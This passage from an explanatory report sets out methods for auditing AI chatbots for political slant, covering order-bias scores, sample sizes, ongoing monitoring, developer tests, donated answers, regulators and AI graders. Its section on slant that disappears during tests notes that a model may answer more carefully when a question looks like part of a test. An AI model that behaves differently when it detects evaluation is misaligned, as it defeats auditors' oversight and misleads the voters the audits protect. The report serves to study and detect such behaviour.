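| 2 | Tarrant won a grant for flood defences. | +1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Tarrant would raise parking charges to pay for more buses. | +1 | 1.00 |
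| 4 | Wicks paid a fine in 2021 for filing his taxes late. | +1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Wicks skipped the only public debate. | +1 | 1.00 |
| 6 | Wicks has run a building firm for eleven years. | −1 | 0.67 |
| 7 | Wicks led the campaign that saved the swimming pool. | −1 | 0.43 |
| 8 | Wicks would sell the golf course to pay for road repairs. | −1 | 0.25 |
| 9 | Tarrant missed a third of last year's council meetings. | −1 | 0.11 |
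| 10 | Tarrant voted in 2023 to close two library branches. | −1 | 0.00 |

The last column adds up to 6.46, so the output bias is 0.65. Five sentences help each candidate, so the input bias is zero and the whole score comes from the order. If the sentences alternated between helping Tarrant and helping Wicks, the score would fall to 0.18. If the order within each pair of sentences also switched from one pair to the next, it would fall to 0.08.

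The score can also separate the effect of omission from that of order. If the answer leaves out the sentence about the libraries, the output bias rises to 0.72, of which 0.11 comes from the choice of facts and 0.61 from their order.

Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020), in *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, describe several related measures. One of them, normalised discounted difference, is

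nDD = (1/*Z*) × Σ |*pᵢ* − *p*| / log₂(*i* + 1)

Here *pᵢ* is one side's share of the first *i* items and *p* is its share of the whole list. The logarithm gives early positions more weight. *Z* is the total for the most lopsided order possible, so the result runs from 0 to 1. The answer in the table scores 1, and both alternating versions score 0.39.

This measure ignores which side benefits. Suppose an assistant gave half its users the answer in the table and the other half a version that put everything helpful to Wicks first. Every answer would score 1 on nDD, but the signed scores of 0.65 and −0.65 would average zero. Auditors need the signed score to detect a slant shared across users, and the unsigned one to measure how lopsided individual answers are.

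Neither number predicts votes. Both depend on the assumption that readers pay less attention further down, which is well established for search results but not for ten sentences of prose. The Kulshrestha score gives the first sentence in the table 29 times the weight of the last, and no experiment supports such a ratio for a short answer. The +1 for the bus plan is also a judgement, and some drivers might give the plan −1.

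When Kulshrestha and colleagues applied their method to 25 political searches on Twitter in December 2015, both the available tweets and the ranking contributed to the bias in the results. An auditor could make a similar comparison for an assistant by scoring the bias of the pages it retrieved and then of its answer. Outsiders usually see only the pages an answer cites, so they can't fully separate biased sources from biased selection.

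### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose a fair assistant would name Tarrant first in half its answers, and auditors want to detect a true rate of *p*. The number of independent answers they need is about

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of judging a fair assistant to be slanted, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a slanted one. For a rate of 55%, *n* is about 780.

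| True first-mention rate | Independent answers needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) recommends asking each question 15 to 25 times, because a model's answers vary by chance. This gives a reliable picture of how the model answers that question. But repeated answers to the same question are often not independent, so 20 answers to one wording reveal much less about other wordings than 20 answers to different wordings would.

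The usual correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per wording and *ρ* measures how alike those answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *ρ* were 0.3, a thousand answers from 50 wordings asked 20 times each would count as only about 150 independent answers. Detecting a 55% rate would take about 5,200 answers at 20 per wording, or about 1,700 at five per wording. Asking many different wordings a few times each is therefore more efficient.

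Repeating the same question is still the best way to check that an assistant picks at random which candidate to name first. An assistant that always starts with Tarrant for one wording and always with Wicks for another could name each first 50% of the time overall. Repeating one wording 20 times would reveal this, because an assistant choosing at random with equal odds would start with the same candidate every time in only about two of every million such tests.

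Checking different places, dates and user histories requires many more answers. Detecting a difference in first-mention rates between Democrats and Republicans, say 50% versus 55%, takes about 1,570 answers for each group. An audit that tested five assistants separately in ten races, for three kinds of user and on four dates, would involve 600 tests and, at 780 answers per test, 468,000 answers. Even if every assistant were fair, about 30 of the 600 tests would appear to show a slant by chance, so auditors have to decide in advance which results count and apply a stricter threshold to the rest.

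### Why results expire

An audit describes how an assistant behaved on the days when the auditors tested it. Companies retrain models, change their hidden instructions and adjust their filters without announcing every change. The web pages an assistant finds also change, especially during a campaign. If the model changed halfway through a month of testing, the published average would not accurately describe either version.

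Metaxa and Engler argue for continuous monitoring. Their project, AI Watchman, asks models the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 appeared to refuse questions about abortion more often, then returned to normal a week later. A single audit could easily have missed this change or recorded it as the model's usual behaviour. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that the timing does not prove what caused the change.

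In 2024, Cen and colleagues asked some questions whose answers should have stayed the same all season and others whose answers depended on events. This helps to distinguish changes in the model from changes in the campaign, because a sudden shift in answers to the first kind of question points to a change in the model.

Frequent small samples are imprecise. A sample of 100 independent answers a day has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and pooling a week of them reduces it to about four. Monitoring will catch an assistant that suddenly starts naming one candidate first most of the time, but it could miss a drift from 50% to 52% until after the election.

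### Who can see what

| Who checks | Slant that every user gets | Slant that only some users get | Slant that disappears during tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes, if it looks | Yes, from its records | Yes, from its records |
| Outsiders using the public product | Yes | Only for the kinds of user they imitate | Probably not |
| Volunteers who donate their answers | Yes, with enough of them | Only if enough of those users volunteer | Usually |
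| Regulators or auditors with inside access | Yes | Yes, if the records are complete | Yes, if the records are complete |

The third column matters because a slant that affects only a few users barely changes the overall rate. Suppose an assistant always named Tarrant first for 5% of users and treated everyone else fairly. Tarrant would come first in 52.5% of all answers, and auditors would need about 3,100 answers to detect the slant. Auditors who already knew which users to imitate would need only six answers, because six fair coin tosses all come out the same only about 3% of the time.

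A slant can also disappear during tests. Auditors tend to use new accounts and ask many neatly worded questions. A company could recognise this pattern and treat those accounts differently. A model might also answer more carefully when a question looks like part of a test, even if nobody planned for it to do so.

### Developers' own tests

OpenAI's political bias test has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades every answer from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias defined by OpenAI, with 1 the most biased.

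In October 2025, the worst-case bias scores of two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones. The most common problems were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and language that amplified the user's slant. Even OpenAI's reference answers did not score a perfect zero, so small differences between scores may mean little.

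OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. This figure is weak evidence that ChatGPT's political answers are unbiased, because most responses are not about politics. If requests for voting advice were as rare on ChatGPT as in Anthropic's sample of Claude conversations, all the answers to them could be biased and the overall rate would still be only about 0.01%. The share of answers to election questions that are biased would be far more informative. OpenAI's 2026 election statement refers to this test but gives no new scores.

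Anthropic compares pairs of answers to requests from opposing political sides and scores them for even-handedness. In April 2026, it reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It has published its method and questions, so outsiders can repeat the test. Comparing pairs is better for finding unequal depth than grading one answer at a time, but the score does not show which side the failures favoured. If most of Opus 4.7's remaining 5% hurt the same party, that would be a shared slant.

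A separate Anthropic test used 300 harmful election requests, such as requests to write misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. The two models responded appropriately 100% and 99.8% of the time. These results concern misuse by users, so a model that writes slanted voter guides could still get a perfect score.

Neither company's published bias test measures which candidate comes first or which facts about a candidate are missing. The companies could measure both more easily than anyone else, since they have the records and can test a model before its release. They also choose the questions and decide what to publish. Anthropic has asked three outside organisations, including The Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, to review its models' behaviour in political conversations, among other things.

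### Tests of the public product

Outside auditors can choose their own questions and publish whatever they find. They can also compare companies on equal terms, as Forum AI did when it asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics, according to Bloomberg Government.

Auditors should test the app that voters use. Many studies use the developers' interface instead because it is cheaper and easier to automate, but it can lack the app's safeguards, hidden instructions and memory of earlier conversations. Metaxa and Engler point out that the same model can behave differently inside different products, and that a phone may run a smaller model than the website does.

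Assistants that remember past chats are particularly hard to audit. An auditor can type "I am a Republican", but a real user's assistant may have inferred much more from months of chats about church, hunting or a child's school. Auditors can build similar histories on test accounts, but this takes considerable work, and they can only test the histories they think of.

Companies can also obstruct this work. Metaxa and Engler expect that some may take legal action, as some social media companies did, and want legislators to protect researchers who audit or monitor models.

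### Answers donated by users

For their study of Google Search, Robertson and colleagues collected 105,327 results pages from the browsers of 276 volunteers in 2018 and 227,659 pages from 459 volunteers in 2020. *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (Robertson, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) had earlier done the same with 187 people. Weighting results by their Google ranking moved a page's average political lean to the right, because results near the bottom leaned further left. Researchers could compare weighted and unweighted averages in donated chatbot answers to separate order from selection.

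Donated answers come from real accounts with real histories, so a company would find it harder to treat them as a test. But users choose their own questions, so Democrats and Republicans may get different answers because they asked different things. In the 2020 data, small differences in the news that Google showed to strong Republicans and independents were no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the search terms. Chatbot auditors could remove personal details from the donated questions and put the questions to fresh accounts. A consistent difference between the donated answers and the new ones would point to personalisation or to a company recognising the test.

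The small number of volunteers is a bigger obstacle. If 8% of them used a chatbot for election information, as in the Pew survey, a panel of 459 would include about 37 such people, spread across many electoral races. A browser extension also cannot record what happens in a phone app.

Chatbot conversations reveal more about volunteers than search terms do, and they may mention relatives who never agreed to take part. A browser extension could reduce this privacy risk by picking out the election answers on the volunteer's own computer, removing names and uploading only those answers. But this would also discard some of the conversation history needed to explain why an answer was slanted.

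### Epstein's monitoring network

Robert Epstein runs the largest project of this kind in the United States. In his 2023 Senate testimony, he reported that his team had saved more than 2.5 million pieces of short-lived online content through the computers of 2,742 voters in ten swing states in 2022. By the time he testified, the network had more than 13,000 registered voters in all 50 states, had saved over 66 million items and had cost $3 million. The project's dashboard, Digital Shield's *“Ephemeral Experiences” Captured*, now refers to tens of thousands of voters.

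Epstein argues that companies personalise what they show, so anyone who wants to know what voters see has to look at real voters' screens. He is right about that and about the need to save content before it disappears, but his conclusions are much less well supported.

In *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Kruzel (2019) examined Epstein's first network, which consisted of 95 people, 21 of them undecided, over 25 days in 2016. Epstein's team paid online raters to judge whether the search results were biased, and critics objected that he had not defined bias. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, told Kruzel that Epstein's paper did not explain how it used these searches to estimate that millions of votes had shifted.

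The team also discarded the results of Gmail users, whose searches looked less biased. It suggested that Google might have recognised these volunteers through their email accounts and shown them unbiased results. This is possible, and auditors should worry about such evasion. But the data would look the same if Google's results were less biased than Epstein believed, so he should not have assumed his explanation was right and discarded the contrary evidence. He could have tested the explanation by randomly assigning volunteers to search with or without a Gmail account.

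Epstein told the senators that Google stopped its manipulation on the day three of them wrote to its chief executive about his findings. A change on one day might also have come from the news or a routine update. A larger network does not solve these problems. Independent researchers would need to see the saved pages, the rating instructions and the rules for excluding data.

### Regulators and accredited auditors

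The European Union now has a legal route to inside access to ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, its first such designation of an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

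Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function and include risk assessments, independent audits and access to data. It is less clear whether the duties also cover answers that ChatGPT writes without searching. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the designation defensible but expects its consequences to depend on how the Commission applies it, because ChatGPT works differently from a traditional search engine.

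An auditor with full access could read the hidden instructions, list every model version and see which experiments the company ran on small groups of users. Unlike an outsider, the auditor could also count first mentions in millions of real answers and compare the answers given to ordinary accounts with those given to accounts that look like test accounts. But reading the instructions would not reveal a slant that the model picked up in training, and the company might have deleted older conversations or supplied incomplete records.

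Inside access also creates a serious privacy risk, since voters' conversations reveal their political opinions. A government seeking re-election should not be able to read them. The auditor could write the counting program and the company could run it under supervision, returning only totals for groups of, say, at least 1,000 users. Reporting only group totals would, however, make a slant aimed at a very small group harder to find. Independent auditors approved by several parties would also be more credible than officials who answer to the incumbent.

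### Disputes over the facts and the graders

The most contested part of any audit will be the list of facts an answer should include. Tarrant's campaign will want the list to include the flood grant but not the missed meetings. Official records and local reporting are a sensible starting point, since, according to CyberScoop, chatbots still give voters a less complete picture than state and local sources do.

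Each campaign could nominate facts, and a panel of editors with different politics could check them and rate their importance. The auditors should calculate the results for two lists of facts, one with the disputed items and one without. If the assistant includes 80% of the facts that help Tarrant and 50% of those that help Wicks on both lists, the dispute does not matter much. If the gap disappears on one list, the auditors should report that the result depends on a political judgement.

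Auditors can publish a digital fingerprint of their list of facts before testing and the list itself afterwards. This keeps developers from preparing for those particular facts, and anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that the auditors did not change the list after seeing the answers.

AI graders make large audits affordable, but they have biases too. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 regraded a subsample of 250 prompts that Claude had graded. Their grades differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The graders applied different standards of even-handedness, so switching graders could change a company's score even if its assistant stayed the same.

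Auditors can rely less on AI graders by using simple programs for anything that only requires counting. For the rest, they can replace the candidates' names with random letters and have the AI grade each answer twice, swapping the letters the second time. The AI will still recognize a famous politician from their record. People from different parties should also grade a sample, and auditors should publish how often these graders agreed with each other and with the AI.

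Ratings by ordinary users, like those described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, can supplement a list of facts but not replace it, because users cannot notice that an answer omits a fact they have never heard of.

### A protocol for testing before an election

A public protocol should fix the method before anyone sees the results. For a national election with many two-candidate races, it could contain the following steps:

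1. Register the plan three months before election day, including the products, races, measures and thresholds, with a fingerprint of the fact lists and of any questions held back.
2. Collect 350 questions in voters' own words, spread across well-known and obscure races, and ask each five times in every weekly round. This makes 1,750 answers per assistant, enough to detect a 55% first-mention rate if answers to the same question are moderately alike.
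3. Ask ten of the questions 20 times each, to check that the first candidate really varies.
4. Use the public apps from several places, with new accounts, accounts with a long history and accounts that state a party. Mix the election questions with ordinary ones.
5. Run name-swap tests with invented candidates.
6. Compare the results with answers donated by volunteers.
7. Send each developer its results for comment a week before publication, and publish the questions, answers and grades with the date and model version.

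The protocol should also define a pass, and a good standard would require the whole 95% confidence interval for the first-mention rate to lie between 45% and 55%. This is better than passing any assistant in which no slant is found, because an audit of 30 answers would miss almost any slant. An assistant that picked the order at random would have an 80% chance of passing with about 1,050 answers, and a higher chance with the 1,750 in each round.

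Testing six assistants on the 350 questions for eight weeks would produce 84,000 answers. Cen and colleagues collected more than that on a typical day in 2024. Setting up the account histories, having people grade the answers and compiling fact lists for dozens of local races would take far more work than collecting the answers. The first full results should come out at least a month before election day, or before postal voting begins if that is earlier, so that companies have time to fix the problems auditors find and auditors have time to test the fixes.
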